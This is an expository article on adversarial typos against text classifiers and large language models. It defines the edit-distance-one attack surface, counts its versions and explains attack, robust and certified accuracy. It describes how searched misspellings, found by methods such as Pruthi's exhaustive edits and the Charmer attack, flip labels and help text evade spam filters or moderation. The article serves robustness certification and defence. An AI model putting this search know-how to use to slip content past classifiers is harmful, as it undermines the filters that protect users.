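# Certifying text classifiers against edit-distance-one typos: attack surfaces, attack accuracy and exact robust accuracy

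## How a typo can change a classifier's answer

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list. For example, a spam filter returns "spam" or "not spam", and a sentiment classifier returns "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers train a model on texts that people have already labelled, adjusting it until its labels agree with the human labels. Then they measure its standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test examples that it labels correctly.

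Standard accuracy measures performance on clean text only, but some people deliberately write text that a classifier will get wrong. Spammers misspell words so that a filter misses them but a human can still understand the message. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, describe the same trick as a way to evade content moderation.

Certifying a classifier against typos means proving, for a given sentence, that no typo from a stated set changes a correct label. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) considered an adversary who may put one small typo (a letter inserted, deleted, substituted or swapped with its neighbour) inside every word of a sentence at once. The number of possible sentences multiplies with each word, so for most classifiers nobody can check them all. Jones and colleagues built a classifier for which the check is feasible.

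### How BERT splits a word

Most experiments on this problem use BERT, a neural network introduced in *BERT* (2018). The network first learns from unlabelled text (pre-training), and then all of its parameters are adjusted using labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning). For classification, a special marker is placed in front of the sentence. The network computes a list of numbers at the marker's position, which serves as a summary of the sentence, and predicts the label from that list.

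BERT works on subwords rather than letters. Subwords are pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, and each has its own vector (a list of numbers learned in training). *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) describes the splitting procedure, WordPiece, which starts at the left of the word, takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches, and repeats on whatever remains. If nothing matches at any step, the whole word becomes a single "unknown" marker, according to the formal definition in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020).

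BERT's vocabulary contains common words whole, so "nature" is one subword. Changing one letter breaks the match. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) give the example of "natuee", which WordPiece splits into "nat", "ue" and "e". The network learned the vectors for these pieces from other words, and Kumar and colleagues argue that no combination of the three comes close to the vector for "nature". A human reader can still recognize the misspelled word, but BERT receives only the three unrelated pieces.

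Some typos leave a word's subwords intact. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, note that "robustnesss" still yields "robust" and "ness", plus a stray "s", whereas "inspird" yields "ins", "pi" and "rd" and keeps nothing of "inspire". The damage therefore depends on which letter changes, and an adversary can choose that letter.

### One chosen edit

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) clearly showed in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* that a typo can change BERT's answer. They fine-tuned BERT to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and it got 90.3% of them right. They then attacked each review with a program that tried every permitted single edit until the label flipped or the options ran out. An edit could swap two neighbouring letters inside a word, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. The program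 did not edit short words or very common ones.

One edit per review reduced BERT's accuracy to 45.8%, and two reduced it to 24.6%. Accuracy can fall far below the 50% expected from random guessing because the attacker searches for edits that cause errors. For example, changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" in a review that called a film "relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" switched BERT's answer from positive to negative. People could still recognize the original sentiment in 48 of 50 attacked reviews that BERT now got wrong, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews, in a test by Pruthi and colleagues.

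Pruthi and colleagues also found that typos hurt a network that works on whole words less than one that works on single letters, even though a misspelt word is missing from the word-level network's vocabulary. The word-level network's accuracy dropped from 79.2% to 58.6%, while the letter-level network's dropped from 70.3% to 32.6%. They explain this by counting the attacker's options. A word-level model turns nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" into the same unknown marker, so trying another misspelling rarely changes the model's input. For BERT and the letter-level network, each misspelling is a new input and another chance of an error.

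### Random typos and chosen typos

A classifier's robustness to typos can be measured on average or in the worst case. Someone who runs a customer-service system wants to know how much ordinary bad typing lowers accuracy, averaged over the typos people happen to make. Someone who runs a spam filter needs the worst case, which is whether any permitted typo gets a message through. If a sentence has a thousand misspelt versions and the classifier errs on one of them, its average error rate over those versions is 0.1%, but it fails on the sentence against an adversary who can find that one version.

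Sun and colleagues tested how much the choice of word matters, using film reviews that BERT classified with 92.9% accuracy before any typos. They ranked the words of each sentence using the network's gradients, which indicate how strongly its error responds to each word. One typo in a randomly chosen word lowered accuracy to 86.1%, compared with 69.0% for the most influential word and 91.7% for the least influential. Pruthi and colleagues got a much lower accuracy on similar reviews by trying all of the words. A more thorough search should lower accuracy, but their BERT also had less training data, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

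Enough random typos can still do a lot of harm. Kumar and colleagues, who say they model the average case, replaced 5% of characters with those on neighbouring keys in both the training and test data. BERT's F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) on film reviews fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

However, certification concerns only the worst case, and little can be inferred about that from the average effect of random typos. Random typos are relevant to certification mainly as evidence of how a typo changes a classifier's answer.

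### Large language models in 2026

Typos still cause errors in models newer than BERT, according to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, published in August 2026. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested four open-weight models of seven to nine billion parameters on four benchmarks: yes/no questions about a passage, physical common sense, choosing how a text continues, and school mathematics. In each question they misspelt one word in ten, at random, either by hitting a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. The open models answered 1,000 questions per benchmark, with three repetitions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 answered 100 per benchmark. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

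| Model | Unaltered | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

Accuracy fell most in mathematics, where swapping letters took Qwen3.5-9B from 84.5% to 56.9%. On the yes/no questions, which are the closest to text classification, the open models lost between 5 and 12 points. Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 was more sensitive to typos when it reasoned at length before answering. With only 100 questions per benchmark, a single score can be off by several points (without reasoning, GPT-5.4 even gained three points on text continuation when letters were swapped), but the average losses are too large to be noise.

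Zhu and colleagues attribute the errors to broken subwords. Adding filler such as "um", which lengthens a question without splitting any of its words, barely changed accuracy. Across 4,160 cases that the open models had answered correctly in clean form, the more a typo fragmented the text, the more likely the answer was to become wrong, even after they controlled for length. But simulated scanning errors fragmented the text more than swapped letters did and barely reduced a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy, so the kind of fragment seems to matter as well as the number. What the typo changes also matters, since in the mathematics problems a swap that hit a number turned a right answer wrong 77% of the time, against 33% for other swaps.

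*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, August 2026) measured the fragmentation directly. It counted the subword insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean sequence into the corrupted one, then divided by the length of the clean sequence. With WordPiece, the result was 0.72 when 10% of characters were randomly changed and 0.09 when 10% of words were removed, a ratio of 7.8. Other tokenizers had ratios from 6.2 to 9.8, and the ratio fell towards 4 with heavier corruption.

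Those ratios somewhat overstate the effect. If each character has a one-in-ten chance of changing, about 40% of five-letter words are altered, whereas the comparison deletes only 10% of words. Tao and colleagues report that, per edit, a changed character displaces 2.7 to 3.7 subwords and a deleted word displaces 1.0 to 1.7. The difference is still clear, and it is odd from a human point of view, since a missing word usually hinders a reader more than a wrong letter does.

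They also found that a letter-level model kept 70% of its performance when 10% of characters changed at random, while comparable subword models kept about 53%. Pruthi and colleagues' letter-level network, however, did badly against edits chosen by an adversary. The models and tasks differ, so these results don't clearly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to infer robustness to an adversary from robustness to noise.

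Other recent studies measured smaller effects. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), keyboard typos in French text lowered the scores of six language models by between 0.89 and 4.02 percentage points. It is unclear whether larger models are more robust. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), heavy typos flipped 16.0% of a 0.8-billion-parameter model's answers and 6.0% of a 9-billion-parameter model's. But in *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical models of 0.3, 1 and 7 billion parameters, which lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy under a broad mix of misspellings and formatting changes. None of these studies searched for the most harmful change, which would presumably have a larger effect. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) describes an attack that searches for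 typos that lead language models to wrong answers.

### Three baselines and an encoding

Jones and colleagues compare several ways of using BERT as a classifier under attack. The simplest is BERT fine-tuned on each task's clean training data, with no defence.

BERT with data augmentation also trains on four copies of every example with random typos added, in the hope that the network learns to give misspelt versions the same label. Pruthi and colleagues had already tried a similar method and found that it didn't help against one chosen edit, with accuracy of 41.0% compared with 45.8% without it. A stronger method from image recognition uses gradients during training to find the most harmful inputs. Jones and colleagues could not apply it because a typo changes the number of subwords, and gradient search needs inputs of a fixed shape.

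Pruthi and colleagues proposed placing a typo corrector in front of BERT as a defence. The corrector is a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and carries information along. It predicts each intended word and passes the repaired sentence to BERT. For each word, it receives the first letter, the last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. Swapping two inner letters therefore does not change its input, and accuracy on film reviews stayed at 88.3% when the attacker could only swap letters. Accuracy fell to 75.0% when the attacker could make a single edit of any available type. The version that Jones and colleagues use replaces any word the corrector does not recognise with the neutral word "a".

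Correcting typos remains hard in 2026. When Zhu and colleagues put a spell-checker in front of Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 30% of the performance lost to neighbouring-key typos on yes/no questions. When the typos were letter swaps, it lowered performance further, because it often replaced the typo with a real but wrong word.

These three are heuristic baselines, meaning that none of them has a usable guarantee over the full set of typos. The encoding-based defence replaces each word with a code instead of guessing the intended word. The codes come from a fixed table, which Jones and colleagues build once and reuse for every task. A word shares its code with most of its typos and often with some other words. BERT receives only the codes, both in training and in use, so two sentences with the same codes must get the same label. If all the misspelt versions of a sentence produce only a few code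 sequences, running BERT on each sequence gives the label for every version. However, BERT cannot distinguish words that share a code, so accuracy on clean text drops.

### The six tasks

The comparison uses six tasks from GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled to test language understanding across many kinds of text. Three of the tasks test entailment or something close to it, meaning whether one text settles a claim or question in another.

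| Task | Input | Question |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | A film review | Is it positive or negative? |
| MRPC | Two passages from online news | Do they mean the same? |
| QQP | Two questions from the site Quora | Do they mean the same? |
| MNLI | A premise, from one of ten kinds of source, and a hypothesis | Does the premise entail the hypothesis? |
| QNLI | A question and a sentence | Does the sentence contain the answer? |
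| RTE | A premise, from earlier entailment contests, and a hypothesis | Does the premise entail the hypothesis? |

Jones and colleagues left out three of GLUE's nine tasks. They left out WNLI because most models cannot beat always giving the most common answer. They left out STS-B and CoLA because GLUE scores both by a correlation over the whole test set, while worst-case accuracy is computed from individual examples. It counts an example as correct only if the classifier is right on every permitted misspelling of the sentence.

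## Defining the attack surface and counting it

Whether a classifier is robust to typos depends on which typos count. A spam filter might withstand every swap of neighbouring letters and still fail when a sender deletes a letter. The attack surface of a sentence x, written B(x), is the set of all versions of x that an adversary may submit. It includes x itself, because the adversary may leave the text unchanged.

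To define an attack surface, a researcher must decide which edits the adversary may make, which letters they may introduce, where in a word they may occur, which words they may change, and how many are allowed. Published studies differ on all of these.

### Which edits and which letters

People who mistype a word usually replace a letter, insert one, leave one out or swap two adjacent letters. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, take these four errors from earlier research on typing, and both Pruthi and colleagues and Jones and colleagues allow all four. Other studies allow fewer. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, count only replacements as typos. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*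 (2026), a typo either replaces a letter or doubles it, so "a" can become "s" or "aa".

*AdaptDel* (2025) counts edits to the sequence of tokens that a tokenizer produces, rather than to letters, and the researcher can choose any combination of deletions, insertions and substitutions. A small distance in tokens is quite different from a small typo. If the tokens are BERT's subwords, the one-letter typo "natuee" is three edits away from "nature", because turning one subword into "nat", "ue" and "e" takes a substitution and two insertions. Replacing "good" with "bad" takes only one edit.

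Replacements and insertions also require choosing a new letter. Fingers tend to hit neighbouring keys, so Pruthi and colleagues allow only keyboard neighbours as replacements, and Huang and colleagues allow a single neighbour for each character. Zhao and colleagues also restrict swaps to letters typed by different hands. When they asked volunteers whether the typos looked natural, the volunteers accepted an average of 10.0 of 15 English sentences, compared with 4.8 when the typos were generated without using the keyboard layout.

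An adversary need not type naturally, however, and Jones and colleagues allow any letter of the alphabet. A classifier that is right on every member of a set is also right on every member of any subset, so a guarantee for all letters also covers keyboard neighbours. But the larger set is harder to defend against. Zhao and colleagues found that language models coped better with keyboard-based typos than with unrestricted ones, possibly because the models had seen similar typos in training.

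### Why the first and last letters stay fixed

Pruthi et al. and Jones et al. both leave the first and last characters of every word unchanged, a choice they base on research into reading. Graham Rawlinson reported in a 1976 doctoral thesis that shuffling the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding. In 2003, a cruder version of this claim spread online in a message written in jumbled words, which credited it to Cambridge University.

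Matt Davis, of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, reviewed the evidence and found the message partly right. When a word appears very briefly on a screen, people detect its outer letters more easily than its middle ones and are often unsure of the middle letters' order. But jumbled words take longer to read. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, found that some jumbled sentences are fairly easy to read and others are not. Davis gives the average slowdown in their study as 11%.

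In the first experiment of *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019) tracked the eye movements of 40 people reading sentences in which every word of five or more letters had two neighbouring letters swapped, either at the beginning ("rpoblem"), in the middle ("porblem") or at the end ("problme"). Sentences took about 0.4 seconds longer to read with end swaps than with middle swaps, and about 0.5 seconds longer with beginning swaps than with end swaps. One explanation is crowding, since a middle letter has neighbours on both sides that make it harder to identify, while an outer letter has a space on one side.

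I̶n̶ ̶s̶h̶o̶r̶t̶

The evidence only partly supports the rule. Warrington and colleagues' readers answered 94% of the comprehension questions correctly wherever the swap fell, so people can read many of the typos that the rule forbids. The rule also excludes some common typos, since Zhao and colleagues report that real typing errors tend to fall towards the middle or end of a word.

The rule also permits typos that these experiments did not test, since they only reordered letters. Davis notes that replacing letters slows readers more. Warrington and colleagues also left short words intact, which Davis lists among the reasons the 2003 message was easy to read. Jones and colleagues let the adversary replace letters and alter short words, so some sentences in their attack surface are probably hard for people to read.

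### Which words and how many edits

In their attack, Pruthi and colleagues protect stopwords (very common words such as "the") and words of fewer than four letters, and they require two edits to fall in different words. Zhao and colleagues protect numbers, whether written in digits or in words, because changing a number can change the correct answer.

Huang and colleagues let the adversary replace up to δ characters across the whole sentence, including several in the same word, and tested δ from 1 to 6. Studies of random noise usually set a rate instead of a limit. For example, Zhu and colleagues altered one character per word in 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words.

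Jones and colleagues protect no words and set no limit for the sentence.

### The RobEn surface

The surface that Jones and colleagues use for their robust encodings (RobEn) consists of edit-distance-one perturbations, or ED1 perturbations. In each word, the adversary may do one of the following or leave the word unchanged:

- insert a lowercase letter;
- delete a character;
- substitute any letter for a character;
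- swap two adjacent characters.

Each word must keep its first and last characters. "The movie was miserable" can become "thae mvie wis misreable", which has one typo of each kind. It cannot become "th movie as miserable", because "th" has lost its last letter and "as" has lost its first.

Let the sentence x consist of the words x₁, …, x_L, and let B(xᵢ) be the set of permitted versions of the word xᵢ, including xᵢ itself. The attack surface of the sentence is the product of these sets:

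B(x) = B(x₁) × B(x₂) × … × B(x_L)

The adversary picks one version of each word, and every combination is allowed, so the number of sentences in B(x) is the product of the number of versions of each word.

The product form requires the choice for each word to be independent of the others. A limit on the number of altered words violates this requirement, because a typo in the first word may use up the allowance for the second. Edits to spaces also violate it, because they merge or split words.

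### The label is assumed to stay the same

Jones and colleagues use the same correct label for every text in B(x). If a review was positive before the typos, "positive" counts as the right answer for every altered version.

It is usually reasonable to assume that a typo leaves the correct label unchanged, but a typo can produce another real word. One inner edit turns "friend" into "fiend", "salt" into "slat", and "a moving film" into "a moping film". A classifier that read "moping" literally and changed its answer would be counted as wrong. Pruthi and colleagues say they chose sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection because one or two character edits do not change the correct label in those tasks. The assumption is less safe when every word may change and when the task is entailment, where a single word can decide the answer.

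In *perturber*, a catalogue of text alterations for testing language models, Tran (2026) used a language model to judge whether altered texts kept their meaning. It rated 74% of the pairs with word-level alterations as having the same meaning. This is weak evidence about ED1 typos, because word-level alterations also include synonyms and dropped words, and the test used only six source texts. But it does suggest that researchers should check whether typos preserve meaning rather than assume it.

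### Counting the versions of one word

If a word has n letters, with n at least 3 and no two identical inner letters side by side, the number of versions depends only on n.

| Edit | Distinct results | For "movie" (n = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Insertion | 25n − 24 | 101 |
| Deletion | n − 2 | 3 |
| Substitution | 25(n − 2) | 75 |
| Swap | n − 3 | 2 |
| Total | 52n − 78 | 182 |

A word of n letters has n − 2 inner letters. The adversary can delete any one of them, replace it with any of the 25 other letters, or swap one of the n − 3 pairs of adjacent inner letters.

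Counting insertions takes more care because two of them can give the same string. A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps between its letters, and each gap can take any of 26 letters, so there are 26(n − 1) possible insertions. But inserting an "o" just before or just after the "o" of "movie" gives "moovie" either way. Each inner letter causes one such duplicate, so the number of distinct results is 26(n − 1) − (n − 2) = 25n − 24. The first and last letters cause none, because the adversary cannot insert anything before the first letter or after the last.

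No two kinds of edit produce the same result, because an insertion lengthens the word, a deletion shortens it, a substitution changes one position and a swap changes two.

A doubled inner letter lowers the total by two. In "seen", deleting either "e" gives "sen", and swapping them changes nothing, so the word has 128 versions instead of 130. The formula also fails for two-letter words, which have 27 versions: the word itself and 26 insertions.

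### Counting the versions of a sentence

The words of "the movie was miserable" have 3, 5, 3 and 9 letters, and therefore 78, 182, 78 and 390 versions. Multiplying these gives

78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320,

which is the number that Jones and colleagues report.

The total is much smaller if the adversary may alter only one word of the sentence. Excluding the unaltered forms, the four words have 77, 181, 77 and 389 misspellings, which makes 725 possible sentences including the original. If the adversary may alter up to two words, each of the six pairs of words adds a number of sentences equal to the product of its two misspelling counts. The pairs add 164,118 sentences, for a total of 164,843.

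The table shows how long a classifier that makes 1,000 predictions a second would take to check every version.

| Words the adversary may alter | Sentences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| At most one | 725 | 0.7 seconds |
| At most two | 164,843 | 2 minutes 45 seconds |
| At most three | 14,387,359 | 4 hours |
| All four | 431,842,320 | 5 days |

For these four words, allowing one edit per word gives an attack surface about 600,000 times as large as allowing one edit per sentence. The gap widens with length, because an extra five-letter word multiplies the per-word surface by 182 but adds only 181 sentences to the per-sentence surface.

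For the film reviews in SST-2, Jones and colleagues give an average of about 5 million versions per review when the adversary may alter at most two words. Checking them at 1,000 versions per second would take about 83 minutes per review. When the adversary may alter every word, the average is 10⁹⁷ versions, which would take 10⁹⁴ seconds to check. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The longest reviews dominate this average, and a text of 43 five-letter words has about 10⁹⁷ versions. But even a review of ten five-letter words has about 4 × 10²², which is too many to check.

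### ED1 and Levenshtein distance

"Edit distance one" (ED1) is easy to confuse with Levenshtein distance, the most common measure of how far apart two strings are. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines Levenshtein distance as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. Because this definition doesn't include swaps, turning "movie" into "mvoie" takes two replacements, for a Levenshtein distance of 2, while ED1 counts the swap as one edit.

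Studies that use Levenshtein distance usually apply it to the whole sentence, with a limit of k edits in total, whereas ED1 allows one edit in each word. "Thae mvie wis misreable" is within the ED1 surface of "The movie was miserable", but its Levenshtein distance from that sentence is 5, because the first three words each take one edit and the swap in the last word counts as two.

Levenshtein edits can also fall anywhere, including on the outer letters and the spaces. With an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, "the movie was miserable" has 1,247 versions within distance 1, counting itself. These include 717 of the 725 sentences with an ED1 typo in at most one word, and the other eight are swaps. The remaining 530 versions, such as "th movie was miserable" and "themovie was miserable", are ones that ED1 forbids. The exact count is difficult for larger k because different series of edits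 can lead to the same string, but an upper bound from Abad Rocamora and colleagues puts the number of versions within distance 2 below 1.9 million.

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) certify classifiers at distances 1 and 2. The typo "mvoie" is two edits from "movie", so only a certificate at distance 2 covers it. That certificate also covers every other pair of edits in the sentence, but not a typo in each of three words.

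### Five surfaces compared

The last column of this table gives the number of versions of "the movie was miserable", including the original.

| Surface | Edits | Where | Limit | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues | Insertion, deletion, swap, replacement by a keyboard neighbour | Inner letters; no stopwords or words under four letters | One or two words per sentence | Under 71,000 (two words) |
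| Huang and colleagues | Replacement by one keyboard neighbour | Any letter | δ letters per sentence | 1,351 (δ = 3) |
| RobEn (ED1) | Insertion, deletion, swap, replacement by any letter | Inner letters of every word | One edit per word | 431,842,320 |
| Inner-letter permutation | Any reordering | Inner letters of every word | None | 30,240 |
| Free Levenshtein edits | Insertion, deletion, replacement | Anywhere, including spaces | k edits per sentence | 1,247 (k = 1) |

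The figure for Pruthi and colleagues is an upper limit. Their rules don't allow changes to "the" and "was", which leaves at most 182 × 390 = 70,980 combinations, and the keyboard rule removes many of those.

Huang and colleagues allow one possible replacement for each of the 20 letters, so the count is the number of ways to choose up to three letters, which is 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351. The same method gives the 2,951 altered versions (26 + 325 + 2,600) that they report for the 26-letter review "you 've seen them a million times ." Under ED1 the same review has more than five trillion. Their largest attack surface for any SST test sentence grows from 206 versions at δ = 1 to 21,116 at δ = 2 and 1,436,026 at δ = 3, and they could not check every version for larger δ.

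Jones and colleagues also test inner-letter permutation, in which "miserable" can become "melbasire". A word with n different letters has (n − 2)! versions. This is fewer than under ED1 for words of up to seven letters, and more for longer words.

A larger surface does not necessarily include a smaller one. The RobEn surface contains that of Pruthi and colleagues, so a guarantee for RobEn's surface also holds for theirs. It does not contain most inner-letter permutations or the surface of Huang and colleagues, who allow several typos in one word and changes to outer letters, as in their example of "your" becoming "tour". A classifier could therefore withstand all 431,842,320 RobEn versions of a sentence and still fail on one of the 1,351 versions in a smaller surface.

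These differences make published results hard to compare. Tran notes that researchers usually write their own code for alterations, so "typos" in two studies may refer to different edits. The catalogue tries to solve this by giving each of 68 alterations a fixed name and definition. It has separate entries for character-level typos, realistic typing errors (which include missed spaces and phonetic slips), merging two words, and splitting one. A shared catalogue makes random tests repeatable, but a worst-case guarantee also requires the full set of permitted results, which the definition of ED1 provides.

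## Attack accuracy, robust accuracy and certified accuracy

For a given attack surface B(x), there are four ways to score a classifier f. Suppose the test set has n sentences x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Standard accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Attack accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

Robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min 1[f(x̃) = yᵢ], with the minimum over all x̃ in B(xᵢ)

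Certified accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ c(xᵢ, yᵢ)

In the formula for attack accuracy, the attack a is a program that takes a sentence x and returns one member of B(x), usually the most harmful one it finds. In the formula for robust accuracy, the minimum is 1 if f is right on every member of B(x) and 0 otherwise. In the formula for certified accuracy, c(xᵢ, yᵢ) is 1 if a given method proves that f gives the label yᵢ to every member of B(xᵢ), and 0 if the method cannot prove this.

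These scores often go by other names. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, call robust accuracy "exhaustive accuracy", and Huang and colleagues call it "oracle accuracy". "Adversarial accuracy" usually means attack accuracy, and "verified accuracy" usually means certified accuracy.

### The order of the scores

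For any classifier, any attack and any sound certification method,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

A method is sound if it never certifies an example that has a failing version. For a sound method, the ordering holds on each test example. If f fails on some member of B(x), the method cannot certify the example, so c is 0 whenever the robust term is 0. If f is right on every member of B(x), it is right on a(x), which is one of those members, so the attack term is 1 whenever the robust term is 1. Averaging over the test set preserves these inequalities.

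A successful attack proves that an example is not robust, since anyone can run the misspelt sentence through the classifier and see the error. A failed attack does not prove that the example is robust, because the search may have missed a misspelling that causes an error. A certificate proves that no such misspelling exists, but a failed attempt to certify an example does not show that one does. If a researcher runs both methods on the same classifier, the difference between attack accuracy and certified accuracy is the share of examples whose robustness remains unknown.

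The lower bound holds only if the certificates are sound, and software for producing them has had bugs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which one team reported verifying 100% of a set of image-recognition problems. No other team could find a counterexample, but the result was wrong because of a problem with an external solver. To catch such errors, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that standard attacks do not find. They ran leading verifiers on these networks and found bugs in three of the verifiers.

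Another weakness of most proofs is that they assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round the numbers inside a neural network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that current verifiers therefore cannot rule out every failure of the program that actually runs. Checking every version of a sentence avoids this problem because it runs the program itself.

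### Attack success rate

Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because B(x) includes the unaltered sentence. Attack accuracy can exceed standard accuracy, because a typo sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, as random letter swaps did for GPT-5.4 on text continuation.

Attack accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy if the attack skips sentences the classifier already gets wrong and these still count as errors. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) follow this rule for images in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacking only correctly classified images and counting the rest as errors.

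Many papers report an attack success rate instead, the share of originally correct examples that the attack turns into errors. If the attack leaves wrong answers alone, the conversion is

attack accuracy = standard accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

For example, Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked a BERT model that classified 92.43% of SST-2 reviews correctly. Their 2024 attack, Charmer, succeeded on 64.02% of those reviews with a single edit, so attack accuracy was 92.43% × 0.3598, or about 33%. They had trained a second BERT model to resist changes to whole subwords. Its standard accuracy was 80.94% and the attack's success rate was 67.34%, so its attack accuracy was about 26%. The success rates differ by only about three points, but the attack accuracies differ by about seven because the second model also makes more mistakes on clean text.

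The conversion fails for papers that define the success rate differently. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) divides by all examples, including those that the classifier already got wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 examples right and an attack breaks 40 of them. The success rate is 50% under the usual definition and 40% under *RobustBlack*'s. Attack accuracy is 40%, but putting the 40% success rate into the formula above would give 48%.

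### Why random sampling is not enough

If B(x) is too large to check in full, testing a random sample can limit the share of versions that fail, but it can't rule out failures. Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 of the 431,842,320 ED1 versions of "the movie was miserable" uniformly at random, and the classifier gets all of them right. If a share q of the versions fails, the probability of no failures in the sample is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once q exceeds about 0.03%, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.03% of the versions fail.

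That would be an excellent result for most purposes, but an adversary needs only one version that fails, and 0.03% of 431,842,320 is about 130,000 versions. A review of ten five-letter words has about 4 × 10²² versions, so the same result could leave about 10¹⁹ failures.

A larger sample helps little, because ruling out even a single failing version of the four-word sentence with 95% confidence would take about 1.3 billion random draws. That is three times the number of versions, so checking each version once would take less computation.

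Random draws also rarely include lightly altered sentences. About 97% of the versions have a typo in all four words, and only 725 have a typo in at most one. A sample of 10,000 has less than a 2% chance of including any of these 725, although they are the easiest to read and an adversary may well prefer them.

### All four scores for the same networks

Robust accuracy can be computed exactly when the attack surface is small enough. In their 2025 paper on certification, Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed one Levenshtein edit per sentence. This produced at most 33,742 versions of any SST-2 review and 85,686 of any text in AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic. They could then run the classifier on every version and compare the exact robust accuracy with the results of an attack and two kinds of certificate.

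The classifiers were small convolutional networks that process text letter by letter, and the attack was Charmer. Of the two certificates, LipsLev bounds how much a single edit can change the network's scores, and interval bounds track a range of possible values through the network. The setting p determines how LipsLev measures distances between the vectors that represent letters. The figures below are percentages, averaged over three training runs and measured on the first 1,000 test examples.

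| Score | AG-News, p = 2 | SST-2, p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 74.80 | 63.95 |
| Attack accuracy (Charmer) | 62.20 | 39.68 |
| Robust accuracy (every version) | 62.07 | 39.68 |
| Certified accuracy (LipsLev) | 38.80 | 14.68 |
| Certified accuracy (interval bounds) | 29.10 | 33.94 |

Standard accuracy is low partly because training limited how much an edit could change the networks' outputs, so that LipsLev could certify the networks. The scores are in the order the proof requires.

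Charmer is almost exact here. On AG-News, it missed a version that the classifier gets wrong for about 0.13% of the examples, and on SST-2 its average attack accuracy matches the exact robust accuracy to two decimals. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the same comparison on two more datasets, with three values of p for each dataset, and the gap between attack accuracy and robust accuracy never exceeded 0.17 points.

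The certificates are much looser. On AG-News, LipsLev left about 23% of examples uncertified even though the classifier was right on every version of them, and interval bounds left 33%. On SST-2 the figures were 25% for LipsLev and 6% for interval bounds, so neither method is always better. Both methods assume a worst case more severe than any real edit, and they can't certify an example if that worst case would change the label.

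A loose certificate can still be useful if it is fast. LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds on AG-News, whereas the exact check took 29 seconds. Interval bounds took 32 seconds and proved less than the exact check, so there was no reason to use them on this surface.

### Why the attack may be much looser on a larger surface

A one-edit attack only has to find the right position and the right character. Charmer first tests every position in the sentence, including the gaps between letters, by putting a space there and measuring how much the classifier's error grows. It then tries every character at the most promising positions (20 by default). SST-2 sentences have 214 positions on average, so Charmer leaves most possible edits untested. In tests on BERT, however, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that searching more than 20 positions raised the success rate only slightly.

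When several edits are allowed, Charmer makes the most harmful single edit, keeps it, and looks for the next. This search can miss two edits that do little separately but change the label together. By a rough count, the AG-News text with 85,686 versions at one edit has more than three billion at two.

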